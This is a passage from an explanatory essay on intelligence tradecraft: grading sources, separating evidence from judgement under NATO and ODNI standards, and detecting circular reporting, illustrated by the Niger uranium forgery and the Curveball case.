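Samet concedes part of this. He wanted services to keep updating a record of each source, perhaps with separate figures for different kinds of information, so that a crane operator could be rated good on cargo and poor on politics. But the record would mainly serve the people who manage collection. The report would carry only the single likelihood, and the analyst would no longer see the source's letter grade unless she asked for it.

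Kelly and colleagues mention an alternative by Icard (2023, 2024), who sorts sources into honest, imprecise and dishonest, and contents into true, indeterminate and false. He describes each of the nine combinations in words, so a reader can see whether the doubt comes from a careless witness or from a liar. But an evaluator would often struggle to tell the two apart, and nine categories are too few to distinguish 60 from 80 per cent.

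It would be simpler to replace the 1 to 6 rating with a probability, keep the letter, and add a line on the main reason for doubt. Samet's officers relied mostly on the number, so making it precise would help most, and the letter would still describe the source. None of these experiments compared such a format with the existing one, or checked grades against what later proved true.

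## Keeping what was reported apart from what was concluded

A grade applies to a report as written. If an officer writes her own conclusion into the report, an evaluator may mark it B2, and readers will then take her conclusion for something a usually reliable source witnessed.

### The source's words and the collector's comment

Collectors avoid this by keeping their own remarks out of the body of the raw report. The body records what the source said and how he claims to know it, and a labelled comment holds anything that somebody has added. The label should also show whose comment it is, because sources have theories too. The officer's report from the port might read:

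> The source unloaded a dozen long crates on Tuesday night while soldiers guarded the quay. A colleague told him that the crates held missile parts. *Source's comment:* The navy is probably preparing for an exercise. *Officer's comment:* The source did not know how his colleague had learned this, and asked for more money at the end of the meeting.

The operator could have miscounted the crates in the dark, and his colleague could have been boasting. The exercise is a cargo worker's guess, and the officer's hint at greed may be wrong. A reader can doubt any one of these claims without doubting the others.

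The officer's comment is useful because nobody else in the chain has met the crane operator. But problems can arise when she has been reading other people's reports. Suppose she knows from an intercepted call that the navy expects missile parts this month, and works that into the body of her report. To the analyst, who already has the intercept, it will look as if the crane operator said the same thing. NATO's AJP-2.1 draft warns units that specialise in one kind of collection against borrowing from other units in this way before the staff who combine all sources have done their work. Keeping each unit's reporting separate also leaves an audit trail, which helps an analyst who wants to go back to a collector with a question.

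### Evidence, assumption and judgement

American intelligence agencies also have written rules for separating what was reported from what analysts concluded. Congress ordered reforms in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. The new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued standards for analysts in 2007. The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as Directive 203.

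The third of the nine analytic tradecraft standards in ODNI's Directive 203 requires analysts to distinguish underlying intelligence information from their assumptions and judgements. Underlying information is the material analysts work from, such as raw reports. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument. A judgement is a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts don't have to list every assumption, but they should state one when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap, and explain how the judgement would change if the assumption were false. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators, which are findings that would change the judgement.

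Assumptions are probably the hardest of these to spot, because the person making one often mistakes it for knowledge. An analyst who writes that the soldiers on the quay came from the missile depot may have read it somewhere, or may have assumed it because the crates were long. NATO suggests breaking an analysis down into the assumptions that support it and asking a series of questions about each. Someone can also try to disprove the conclusion using the same information.

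In its instructions for assessments, NATO asks staff to show what they know as fact, where the gaps are and what is analytical assessment. Listing the gaps is useful, but "fact" is a risky heading, because the staff know only that a crane operator reported some crates. ODNI's clumsier phrase makes it easier to remember that the information can be false.

Under two other ODNI standards, analysts should acknowledge significant information that goes against their judgement, and say whether a major judgement is new, unchanged or different from the last one published. If it has changed, they should say whether new information or different reasoning changed it. A later reader who finds that "unlikely" has become "likely" can then tell whether there is a new report to look for.

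### Citations that lead back to the report

Separating evidence from judgement helps much less if the reader can't get to the evidence. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, known as Directive 206, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever they name a source in the text, and whenever a specific judgement, estimate or confidence level depends on one. The endnote gives the source's producer, its date and normally its title, and an identifier precise enough for a reader with the right access to retrieve it. It should point to the most original source that presents the information in a usable form. An analyst who read about the crates in a weekly summary should therefore cite the officer's report that the summary drew on.

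Background reading that doesn't affect any judgement goes in a separate list, if it appears at all, so that loosely related documents don't make weak evidence look stronger than it is.

Analysts also include a source descriptor, a short account of whatever affects the source's quality, such as access, motive, possible bias, expertise and the age of the information. A very brief one might be "a port worker with direct access". For intelligence sources, analysts have to take the descriptor from the original report, and they must flag and explain any substantial change. Without this rule, a source with "indirect access" could become "a well-placed source" after two or three retellings. ODNI also strongly encourages analysts to summarise the sources as a group, covering their strengths and weaknesses, which ones matter most to the key judgements, and which meaningfully support or contradict one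 another.

Some sources disappear, so if an analyst cites a web posting, a telephone conversation or a chat session, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. In a crisis, an agency may publish first and add the sourcing within 30 days. Before releasing an assessment to the public, the agency removes all the sourcing, so outsiders can't trace a published judgement back to the reports behind it.

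ODNI also has a data format for the citations, partly so that collectors can see how and how often analysts use what they gather. The same records could show which assessments depend on a report that turns out to be false.

Neither directive has changed much since 2015. ODNI has made two technical amendments to Directive 203, one concerning the ombuds who handles complaints about biased or politicised analysis and one requiring agencies to train their analysts in the standards every year. *Intelligence Community Directives*, an index from the Federation of American Scientists, dates Directive 206 to 22 January 2015 and lists no replacement. The main addition is a supplementary standard of 2 December 2024 on citing public and commercial data. Federal News Network reports that it also covers services powered by artificial intelligence. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief recommends that analysts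 record the data that went into an AI tool, the prompts, and their reasons for choosing the model.

Such proposals address the worry that generated text can look properly sourced when it isn't. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* describes summaries that have the sections and confidence language of a real assessment, but readers can't tell which sentence is based on which source. When a human analyst writes the assessment, a reviewer can at least ask her what she had in mind.

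### Grade, probability and confidence

A grade rates one report. A probability is how likely an analyst judges something is to be true or to happen. Confidence is how solid the basis for that judgement is. ODNI lets analysts base their confidence on the logic behind the judgement, the quantity and quality of the sources, and their own understanding of the topic.

A report's good grade doesn't imply that a conclusion drawn from it is probable. The crane operator's report of crates may well deserve a B2, and an analyst who believes all of it can still think the navy is unlikely to test a missile this year.

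Two coins show the difference between probability and confidence. Someone who has tossed the first coin a thousand times and seen about five hundred heads will put the chance of heads at 50 per cent, with high confidence. Someone who picks up the second coin in a conjuror's house should also say 50 per cent, because they have no idea which way it might be weighted. But they should have low confidence in that estimate, and ten tosses could change it a good deal.

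In the AJP-2.1 draft, NATO reserves high confidence for good information from several kinds of collection that makes a clear judgement possible. Confidence is moderate if the evidence is open to several interpretations, or if it is credible and plausible but lacks correlation. NATO has five probability terms and ODNI has seven, and their ranges don't line up:

| Analyst's estimate | NATO's term | ODNI's term |
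|---|---|---|
| 3% | Highly unlikely | Almost no chance |
| 15% | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 42% | Even chance | Unlikely |
| 50% | Even chance | Roughly even chance |
| 57% | Even chance | Likely |
| 70% | Likely | Likely |
| 85% | Likely | Very likely |
| 97% | Highly likely | Almost certain |

An analyst who writes "likely" for an ally should probably add the percentage.

ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusion. A reader of "We have moderate confidence that an attack is likely" may blend the two into something like "fairly likely". Using separate sentences makes that mistake harder but doesn't make the two ratings independent. David Mandel and colleagues, who ran some of the experiments on grades, argue that probability and confidence can't be wholly independent.

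An analyst who puts a probability near 100 per cent can't be very unsure of that figure. Suppose she spreads her belief over several candidate probabilities. If they average 50 per cent, they can lie anywhere from 0 to 100. If they average 97 per cent, most must be very close to 100, because there is hardly any room above 97 to balance a low one. The standard deviation of candidates that average *p* can't exceed the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 50 percentage points when *p* is 50 per cent and only 17 when *p* is 97 per cent. "Almost certain, with low confidence" is therefore close to a contradiction. If the analyst only means that her sources are poor, she needs some other reason for putting the probability at 97 per cent.

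NATO's definition of high confidence has a similar problem, because it depends on whether the analyst can make a clear judgement. An analyst with superb sources inside a cabinet that is undecided about going to war should put the chance of war at 50 per cent, and it is uncertain whether that counts as a clear judgement.

The dependence is strongest at the ends of the scale. In the middle, a confidence level still indicates how far the estimate might move if more information came in. A commander who can wait a week for another satellite picture should want to know that. One who has to decide tonight should mostly go by the probability, and he could easily go wrong by lowering it because confidence is low when the analyst has already allowed for her weak sources. Analysts might do better to state the possible movement directly, as in "about 50 per cent now, but a look inside one crate would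 settle it". ODNI's request for indicators comes close to this.

A dispute over an American assessment shows how likelihood and confidence ratings get confused in practice. CIA's *Tradecraft Review 2016 ICA on Election Interference* (2025) re-examined an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. According to DiResta's *Retconning ‘Russiagate’* (2025), the reviewers concentrated on the judgement that Vladimir Putin "aspired to help Donald Trump win", and questioned its high confidence. They preferred the National Security Agency's moderate confidence, according to TRT World's *CIA challenges probe into Russia's support for Trump in 2016 election* (2025), and did not contest the conclusion itself. But the judgement, as DiResta quotes it, has no likelihood term, so a reader can't tell whether moderate confidence should make it less probable or only less well supported.

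### One paragraph, fused and separated

An analyst in a hurry might write this about the port:

> On Tuesday night the navy landed a dozen crates of missile parts at the port, under military guard. A second source confirms the delivery. The coastal missile programme has therefore resumed.

Following the American rules, with report numbers in place of endnotes, she would have to write something like this:

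> We judge there is a roughly even chance that the crates that arrived on Tuesday night held missile parts. We have low confidence in this judgement, because we know of nobody who has seen inside the crates. In report 1, a port worker with direct access, whose earlier reports have mostly been accurate, said that he unloaded a dozen long crates while soldiers guarded the quay. He added that a colleague had told him the crates held missile parts. Report 2, a satellite picture from Wednesday morning, shows long crates on the quay. In report 3, a second informant said that missile parts had arrived, without explaining how he knew. We do not know how the colleague learned what the crates held, or whether the second informant heard it from him. We assume that the soldiers belong to the unit that guards the missile depot. If they do not, only hearsay connects the crates with missiles. New deliveries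 at the depot would make us think missile parts more likely.

A later reader can open report 1 and see that the crane operator never claimed to know what was in the crates. She can ask the second informant's collector whether he knows the colleague, and ask anyone with a better picture which unit the soldiers came from. If the service next year catches the crane operator lying, she can cross out report 1 and still have the crates in the photograph and one unexplained remark, whereas with the first version she would have to keep or discard the whole paragraph.

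The rewriting also changed the content. It removed the navy, because no source had said that the navy landed anything, and the claim about the missile programme, because none of the evidence shows that the programme had ever stopped. It also replaced "confirms" with an open question about who had talked to whom.

The second version is about five times as long, which is a drawback when commanders want brief products. Putting the judgement first, as ODNI asks, lets a busy reader stop after two sentences.

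### How well the standards work

Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, tested whether people applying ODNI's standards to the same report reach the same verdict. Their 15 raters had or were working towards a postgraduate degree, mostly in the humanities, and were used to marking essays. After two hours of joint training, the raters spent four days scoring the same 64 reports with a lightly adapted version of ODNI's scoring guide. Junior analysts, volunteers from Facebook and others had written the reports about invented intelligence problems. The researchers left out the standard on explaining changes because the reports had no predecessors.

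Marcoci and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which here runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when raters give the same report similar scores. It was 0.366 for a single rater's scores, which counts as poor. It rose to 0.498 for the average of two raters' scores and 0.608 for the average of three, just inside the range that counts as good. For the average of all 15, it was 0.897. The researchers therefore advise using at least three raters for each report.

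Nobody discussed the reports, so the higher figures for groups come from averaging, not from people agreeing more. Averaging cancels out personal quirks, so one trio's average is closer to another's than one person's score is to another's. Three raters is a bare minimum, since the interval around the figure for three ran from 0.416 to 0.800. Much of the disagreement came from the standard on effective visuals, which hardly suited these reports. Dropping it raised the figure for three raters to 0.759, about as much as doubling the number of raters.

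One rater felt that the guide rewarded "just putting headings and separating information", even when the writer did it badly. Under such a guide, an analyst could earn marks for a paragraph headed "Assumptions" that lists only harmless ones. Another rater found that a writer could lose more marks for explaining a probability wrongly than for not explaining it at all.

The raters were new to the standards, and experienced assessors might agree with each other more. But each invented problem came with all the information needed to solve it, and Marcoci and colleagues expect real reports to be harder to rate.

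In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle (2025), who spent his career in American intelligence, describes how the real evaluations work. At ODNI, two graders separately score an assessment from 0 to 3 on each standard and then agree on a grade, which a third person reviews. Although this also involves three people, the 0.608 applies to an average of three separate scores, not to an agreed grade. Discussion might produce a better grade than averaging, or the more stubborn grader's score might prevail.

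ODNI's graders also leave out the eighth standard, accuracy, because it is hard to determine, so an assessment can get full marks and still be wrong. A senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency said in 2010 that the agency's products were steadily improving against the standards, and Riehle asks whether that made them any more successful. He thinks the standards might make accuracy more likely by preventing muddled reasoning and unclear writing, but he sees no guarantee. Josh Kerbel, a critic he cites, fears that the standards will become the whole definition of quality and crowd out creative thinking. That seems a smaller danger for the rules on sourcing and on separating reports from conclusions, which let an analyst reach any conclusion as long as she shows what it is based on.

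Trained people can also disagree about whether the same text meets the standards. The CIA has retracted or revised 19 reports, saying it was removing bias. It published three of them in redacted form, and a former reviewer of the president's daily intelligence briefing examines those three in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*. He finds that they make clear judgements, cite reporting and don't try to recommend a policy.

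Accuracy is also hard to check afterwards. Riehle describes a 1951 review in which Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee re-examined 36 of its assessments of communist intentions. The reviewers counted 25 as correct, 3 as wrong and 8 as "not yet proved incorrect", and admitted that the committee had sometimes worded its judgements so equivocally that they left a wide margin of error. The committee had also missed the Berlin blockade and the North Korean attack on the South, and scoring written assessments wouldn't reveal such misses. If each assessment had included a date, the reviewers would at least have known when they could give a verdict on the remaining eight.

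## Checking whether reports confirm each other independently

The analyst's rewritten paragraph about the port left open whether the second informant had heard about the missile parts from the crane operator's colleague. If he had, she has received one man's claim twice, which is circular reporting. If he learned of the parts some other way, she has independent confirmation, because the two reports have different origins and neither influenced the other. She needs a way to find out which happened, and a way to decide how much to believe if she can't.

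### How one origin comes to look like several

A source can sell the same story to two intelligence services. Suppose the crane operator talks to an American officer on Wednesday and a French officer on Friday, and tells neither about the other. One service describes him as "a port worker with direct access" and the other as "a cargo handler who has reported reliably". When the services exchange reports, analysts on both sides will see a story they already know that appears to come from a different source.

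Partner services can also duplicate a report by sharing it, even when the source talks to only one of them. One service passes the crane operator's story to an ally without naming him, and the ally includes it in a report to a third country, which already has the story from the first service. The story can even return, reworded, to the service that collected it.

Sometimes people who attended the same meeting disagree about who made a claim. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a US presidential commission, gives an example. Before the Iraq war, American agencies wrote that Saddam Hussein was personally interested in buying certain aluminium tubes, which most of the agencies thought were for enriching uranium. Their evidence was one report from a partner service. One CIA officer understood that the partner's own intelligence officer had made the remark about Saddam, but another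 CIA officer at the same meeting remembered the exchange differently. The agencies printed the claim without mentioning the doubt.

An analyst may also treat an earlier assessment as if it were new reporting. In 2002 American analysts judged that Iraq was making chemical weapons again. They relied largely on an earlier judgement that Iraq might have been moving such weapons that spring. That judgement relied largely on another, that a particular tanker truck was a possible sign of weapons activity. Each step may have been defensible, but a reader who found three documents on the subject could easily have counted them as three pieces of evidence.

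A report can also return through the press. An official who has read about the crates talks to a journalist, who writes that "officials believe" missile parts have arrived. A month later an analyst finds the article and adds it to her file as an open source. She may give it extra weight because it seems to come from outside the service.

Sources who have been briefed together are harder to detect because they are different people. An exile group might coach three defectors to give the same account, or an adversary might feed one false story to three men it knows to be informants. Their reports would still qualify for a grade of 1 under NATO's 2003 wording, which requires only that the item come from a different source. The service can cause the same problem by asking leading questions. If its officers ask every informant on the coast whether missile parts have arrived, those who hope to be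 paid have a reason to say yes, and their reports will repeat an idea that came from headquarters.

One collector can send in many reports from the same person. The commission criticised the short articles that agencies gave the president each morning, because daily reports on the same topic looked like confirmation even when they all came from one source.

Source protection makes all of this harder to notice. The analyst has no names to compare, and services may change details in the text, so the reports may not look alike. The people who know the names usually know only their own service's sources.

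### Tracing reports back to their origins

The check takes four steps:

1. Write down the claim in one sentence, leaving out everything else in the reports.
2. For each report, follow the citations back to the first person, sensor or document that the claim came from, and ask the collector where the text gives out.
3. Draw a line from each origin to every report that depends on it. Use a dotted line where a link is possible but unproven.
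4. Count the origins twice, once as if every dotted line were real and once as if none were.

Suppose the claim is that the crates held missile parts. Three more reports have arrived at the port desk since the analyst wrote her paragraph.

| Report | What the analyst finds out | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| The crane operator's account | A colleague told him | The colleague |
| The second informant's account | His collector never asked how he knew | Unknown, possibly the colleague |
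| A partner service's report from "a dock employee" | The partner will not discuss the source | Unknown, possibly the colleague |
| A newspaper story quoting officials | The officials had read the crane operator's account | The colleague |
| Another office's summary, citing "several sources" | Its endnotes lead to the crane operator's account and the newspaper | The colleague |

Her five reports have between one and three origins. The satellite picture is not in the table because it shows crates but not their contents. If the claim were only that crates had arrived, the picture and the crane operator would be two origins. An analyst therefore has to count origins for each claim, because the same reports can confirm one claim and leave another with a single origin.

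Dates can rule out some links between reports, since nobody can copy a report that does not exist yet. Shared mistakes are even more useful, because two honest witnesses will often agree on what happened but are unlikely to invent the same wrong name for a ship. If two reports contain the same error, one was probably copied from the other, or both from another source. Differences are weaker evidence that reports are independent, because a story picks up small changes each time someone translates or rewrites it.

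Often a partner service won't name its source. The analyst can still ask a narrower question, such as whether the dock employee heard about the parts from somebody else. The two services could also let one trusted person compare the names and report only whether they match. This protects the sources fairly well, but the partner may refuse, and just by asking, the analyst's service reveals that it has someone at the port.

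If nobody will answer, she should consider both possibilities, that the reports have one origin or three. If both lead to the same decision, the missing answer doesn't matter much. If they lead to different decisions, she should say so in the assessment and look for evidence that could not have come by the same route, such as a photograph of an open crate. Another informant at the same port would help much less.

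### What a possible copy is worth

Suppose the analyst gives the missile claim a 20 per cent chance before she reads anything, and that a source like these would report it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Her starting odds, which compare the chance that the claim is true with the chance that it is false, are 1 to 4. Each independent report multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, which is 4.

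| Reports in hand | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two independent | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three independent | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Three copies of one | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Copies of a report add no evidence because they would exist whether or not the claim was true. An analyst who mistakes three copies for three independent sources will think the claim is nearly certain when she should think it is equally likely to be true or false.

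More often she will suspect copying without being sure. Let *c* be the chance that the second report is a copy of the first, *h* the chance that an independent source would report the claim if it were true, and *f* the chance that he would report it if it were false. A copy always repeats the claim. If the claim is true, the chance of getting a second report that agrees is therefore *c* + (1 − *c*)*h*. If the claim is false, the chance is *c* + (1 − *c*)*f*. The second report multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two, so for both reports together:

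odds after two reports = prior odds × (*h* ÷ *f*) × [*c* + (1 − *c*)*h*] ÷ [*c* + (1 − *c*)*f*]

If there is an even chance that the second report copied the first, its likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. The first report has already brought the odds to 1 to 1, so the second raises them to 1.5 to 1. That is a probability of 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if the reports were independent.

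The result is below 65 per cent, the midpoint between 50 and 80, because *c* is the chance of copying that the analyst would have given before she knew what the second report contained. A copy is certain to agree and an independent source might not, so finding that the reports agree raises the chance of copying, in this example from a half to two thirds. If she still thinks the chances are even after comparing two matching reports, 65 per cent is the right answer.

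Even a small chance of copying greatly reduces what a second report adds. If that chance is 10 per cent, the probability after two reports is 75 per cent, and if it is 25 per cent, the probability is 68 per cent. The top of the formula's last ratio can't be more than 1 and the bottom can't be less than *c*, so a second report can't multiply the odds by more than 1 ÷ *c*, however good its source. With a 10 per cent chance of copying, it can multiply them by at most ten.

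This helps answer Samet's question about what the grade "confirmed" means when a few sources all report the same highly improbable item. Independent sources would hardly ever make the same strange mistake, so *f* is close to zero, and the agreement is either very good evidence or a sign of copying. How much the analyst should believe the item then depends almost entirely on *c*.

Extra reports don't necessarily help either. Suppose the later reports are equally likely to be all copies of the first or all independent. With *h* and *f* as before, the claim is 60 per cent likely to be true after two agreeing reports, 61 after three, 60 after four and 53 after ten. Ten independent sources, each with an 80 per cent chance of reporting a true claim, would rarely all report it, so agreement among all ten makes it more likely that the later reports are copies.

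These figures assume that an analyst can put a number on *c* and that true and false claims are equally likely to be copied, and neither assumption is quite right. Deliberate deception, for instance, produces copies mainly of false claims, so the second report is even weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### The same mistake in sensor networks

Engineers who combine measurements from several instruments have the same problem, which they call data incest or double counting. Suppose two radars, one on the north side of the harbour and one on the south, each estimate the distance to a freighter with a typical error of 2 kilometres. The variance of each estimate is the square of that error, 4. If the radars' errors are unrelated, averaging the two estimates halves the variance to 2. The usual rule adds the reciprocals of the variances to get the reciprocal of the combined variance, and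 ¼ + ¼ = ½.

If the southern station has no radar of its own and only forwards the northern estimate, averaging the two reports returns the same estimate, with a variance of 4, but the rule still gives 2. If the estimate goes round the network and comes back nine times, the calculated standard deviation will fall to about 0.6 kilometres, although nobody has taken another measurement. The computer may then reject a good new reading because it is too far from the estimate.

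If every measurement keeps an identifier as it travels, a station can recognise repeats and drop them, which is the engineers' version of tracing reports to their origins. Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed in 1997, is for networks where that trail is missing. It gives the two estimates weights that add up to 1, so that together they count as no more than one full measurement. If *A* and *B* are the two variances and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1, the combined variance *P* follows from:

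1 ÷ *P* = *w* ÷ *A* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *B*

In the radar example, the variances *A* and *B* are both 4, so the combined variance *P* is 4 whatever the weight. With equal weights, the method averages the two distances. The true variance of that average is 2(1 + *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the errors. It is 2 if the errors are unrelated and 4 if they are identical, so the method's stated variance of 4 is never too small.

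The drawback is that the network gains nothing from combining the radars even when they really are independent. If one variance is 4 and the other 16, *P* is smallest when the better radar gets a weight of 1 and the worse one gets 0, so the method keeps only the better estimate. It does better when the instruments have different strengths. Suppose one sensor has a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and the other has the reverse. Equal weights give 1.8 in both directions, a much better fix on the ship's position than either sensor gives alone.

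An analyst can be cautious with reports in the same way. If she gives each of two equally good reports half its weight, each multiplies the odds by 2, the square root of 4, instead of by 4. Together they multiply the odds by 4, as one report would, and she stays at 50 per cent. That is sensible if she has no idea how likely copying is. If she has good reason to think there is an even chance of copying, it is too cautious, and 60 per cent is better.

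### Uranium from Niger

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the American and British governments claimed that Iraq had been trying to buy uranium in Africa. Official inquiries have since published much of the reporting behind the claim, so readers can count its original sources.

According to *Case Study*, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports in late 2001 and early 2002 describing a July 2000 agreement for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. One supposedly quoted the agreement word for word. The story was consistent with 1999 reporting that a businessman was arranging for Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican to visit Niger. The CIA did not know how the foreign service had obtained the information.

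In February 2002, before the third report arrived, the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger to ask about the reported uranium deal. A former prime minister told him that he knew of no contract, but that he had met an Iraqi delegation in June 1999 and had supposed it wanted uranium. According to *Niger Conclusions*, from the US Senate's 2004 inquiry into the pre-war intelligence, most analysts thought Wilson's information made the reports of a deal more credible, while analysts at the State Department thought it supported their view that Niger was unlikely to be willing or able to sell. The former prime minister was a separate origin, but for a different claim. His impression was some evidence that Iraq was interested in uranium, and his denial was evidence against a contract.

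In October 2002 the agencies put the uranium reports into their joint estimate of Iraq's weapons. The Department of Energy's analysts doubted that the aluminium tubes were for a nuclear programme, but relied partly on the uranium reports to conclude that Iraq was rebuilding one.

A few days later an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome a set of papers that included the supposed agreement. The papers could have settled the matter, but the CIA's analysts didn't try to get copies for months, partly because they believed they already had the full text. They couldn't detect the forged signatures or the faults in the letterhead and stamps from the text alone. The UN's nuclear inspectors, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), recognised the papers as forgeries as soon as they reviewed them.

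The papers referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The CIA's reports gave the same wrong weekday, so an analyst who compared the two would have had good reason to suspect a common origin.

The CIA concluded that the foreign service's reporting was based on the forgeries, and recalled all three reports at the beginning of April 2003. By then the American government had also learned that France had relied on the same papers for its assessment that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The three reports, the journalist's papers and the French assessment therefore all had the same origin. With the illustrative figures from the port, three independent reports would have justified a probability of 94 per cent, and losing one would still have left 80. Because the three reports were copies, they justified 50 per cent at most, and discovering the forgery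 brought the probability back to 20.

The British evidence is harder to judge. In September 2002 the British government published a paper claiming that Iraq had "sought" significant quantities of uranium from Africa, and in January 2003 President Bush repeated the claim in his State of the Union address, attributing it to the British. American officials had chosen that attribution because the British paper was already public. It must have sounded to listeners as if another government had confirmed what the Americans suspected. According to a chronology from the Parliament of Australia, the CIA had expressed reservations to British intelligence before the paper came out.

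British ministers maintained that their evidence was separate from the forgeries. The Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the war, records that the evidence came from another government's intelligence service, and that Britain could not pass it on without that service's consent and had not shared it with the CIA. This may well have been proper conduct towards a partner, but it prevented the CIA, the ally that most needed to trace the evidence, from doing so.

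In *The 'uranium from Africa' claim*, Jones and Smith (2004), two Labour MPs who opposed the claim, tried to trace its sources from published statements. The government spoke in March 2003 of a variety of sources, but they note that a parliamentary committee later found two. One had reported in June 2002 and the other in September, and one of them was documentary and still under investigation. They also quote an IAEA spokesman, who said in May 2004 that the agency had received nothing that appeared to be based on anything other than the forged papers. The foreign secretary had told Parliament that, as he understood it, the service behind the British claim had discussed its evidence with the IAEA. If both men were right, the IAEA knew of the British evidence and thought it came from the forgeries. But the service may have told the IAEA less than the foreign secretary understood.

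In July 2004, an official review under Lord Butler found the intelligence credible and the government's claim well founded, according to *The search for WMD*, a chapter of the Iraq Inquiry's report. The British government did not have the forged papers when it made its assessment. This supports its case, but less than it seems to, because information from a forged document can arrive long before the document does. The CIA did not have the papers either when it received the three reports based on them.

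The Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq after the invasion, found no sign that the country had sought uranium abroad after 1991. It found one offer of uranium, which Iraq had turned down because of sanctions. The Independent's *Butler 'wrong' on Iraq uranium link* reports a nuclear expert's criticism of Butler's finding, and adds that American investigators thought the story implausible because Iraq already had 550 tons of uranium ore concentrate. But a Foreign Office minister told the UK Parliament in November 2004 that the government still believed credible evidence existed. The Survey Group's finding makes the claim less likely to be true, but it doesn't settle where the British evidence came from, since an independent source can also be wrong.

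How far the case was circular depends on which claim one counts:

| Claim | Evidence | Origins |
|---|---|---|
| An Iraqi envoy visited Niger in 1999 | Reporting from 1999, and Iraq's own account in 2003 | At least two |
| Iraq was interested in buying uranium | The former prime minister's impression, and the undisclosed British evidence | One weak origin, and possibly a better one |
| Niger signed a contract to sell it | The three CIA reports, the journalist's papers and the French assessment | One forgery |

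The visit was real, which probably made the forged contract easier to believe, since anyone who checked the story would find that part true. The claim about the contract was entirely circular. The British may have had a separate origin for their claim that Iraq was interested in uranium, but nobody outside the services involved can check, and at least one of their two sources was in doubt. As with any closed trail, the fair approach is to do the count twice, treating the British evidence first as a separate origin and then as another copy, and to keep both answers.

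## Curveball: one source, false confirmation and late withdrawal

The claim that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile plants came mainly from one man, an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany whom American intelligence code-named Curveball. In 2004 the CIA concluded that he had invented it. By then his story had gone into the main American estimate of Iraq's weapons and into US Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations making the case against Iraq.

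### An asylum seeker's story

According to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), Curveball arrived in Munich from North Africa in November 1999 and asked for political asylum. When officers of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, questioned him, he said that he was a chemical engineer, that Iraq had built seven mobile plants for making biological weapons, and that one had started production in 1997. He also claimed to have been there in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers. In 2007 the American television programme 60 Minutes named him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan and described him as a liar, a thief and a poor student.

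The BND shared its notes with the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the American Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that collects information from people. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent almost 100 of Curveball's reports to other American agencies. But the BND wouldn't let American officers question him, saying that he refused to talk to Americans and spoke no English. In fact he had talked to the Germans in English and Arabic, so his words were translated into German and then into English before an American analyst read them.

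Nobody on the American side took responsibility for checking Curveball. Defense HUMINT's officials told the Silberman-Robb Commission, the presidential commission that produced *Case Study*, that they were only a "conduit" and that analysts validated a source by finding his information credible. The Commission disagreed. An analyst can judge whether a story is consistent, technically possible and within the source's claimed reach, but can't tell from the text whether he ever held the job he describes, what he wants in return, or whether somebody else controls him. In the terms of the Admiralty code, Defense HUMINT was using the number, which grades the information's credibility, to set the letter, which grades the source's reliability.

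The technical detail in Curveball's reports made this worse because it impressed the analysts. American contractors found that the design he described would work. This suggested that he, or somebody he had listened to, understood the equipment, but it was hardly evidence that Iraq had built it.

In May 2000 a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA became the only American official to meet Curveball before the war. He was looking for signs that Curveball had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one, which would have supported the story about the accident, but the result was inconclusive. He noticed that Curveball had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English, and he told CIA analysts informally that the man might be an alcoholic. The hangover had little bearing on whether Iraq had mobile plants. Curveball's English should have worried people more, because it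 meant that one of the BND's reasons for keeping Americans away was untrue.

By early 2001 the BND was reporting that Curveball was "out of control" and that it could not find him. The CIA passed this to its own weapons analysts but not to those at other agencies.

### From "cannot confirm" to "high confidence"

American agencies became more certain with each document. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. In October 2001 the CIA's centre for weapons analysis, WINPAC, judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents. In September 2002 George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Senate committees "we know" that Iraq could make them in mobile units. The joint estimate of October 2002 stated with high confidence that Iraq "has" biological weapons, and that most of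 the programme was larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War.

The agencies had nearly all of Curveball's reports by September 2001, so new information from him explains little of the firmer wording of 2002. In April 2002 another foreign service that received his reports told the CIA that it was inclined to believe a significant part of them, but that he had contradicted himself and that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

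Satellite pictures also contradicted Curveball. He had described trailers driving in and out of a site called Djerf al-Naddaf, but the pictures showed a wall across their path. Analysts set this aside, speculating that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. They found buildings at the places he had named and treated them as support for his story, but found no mobile plants there. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote that UN inspectors' years of fruitless searches for the plants "indicate they are well hidden".

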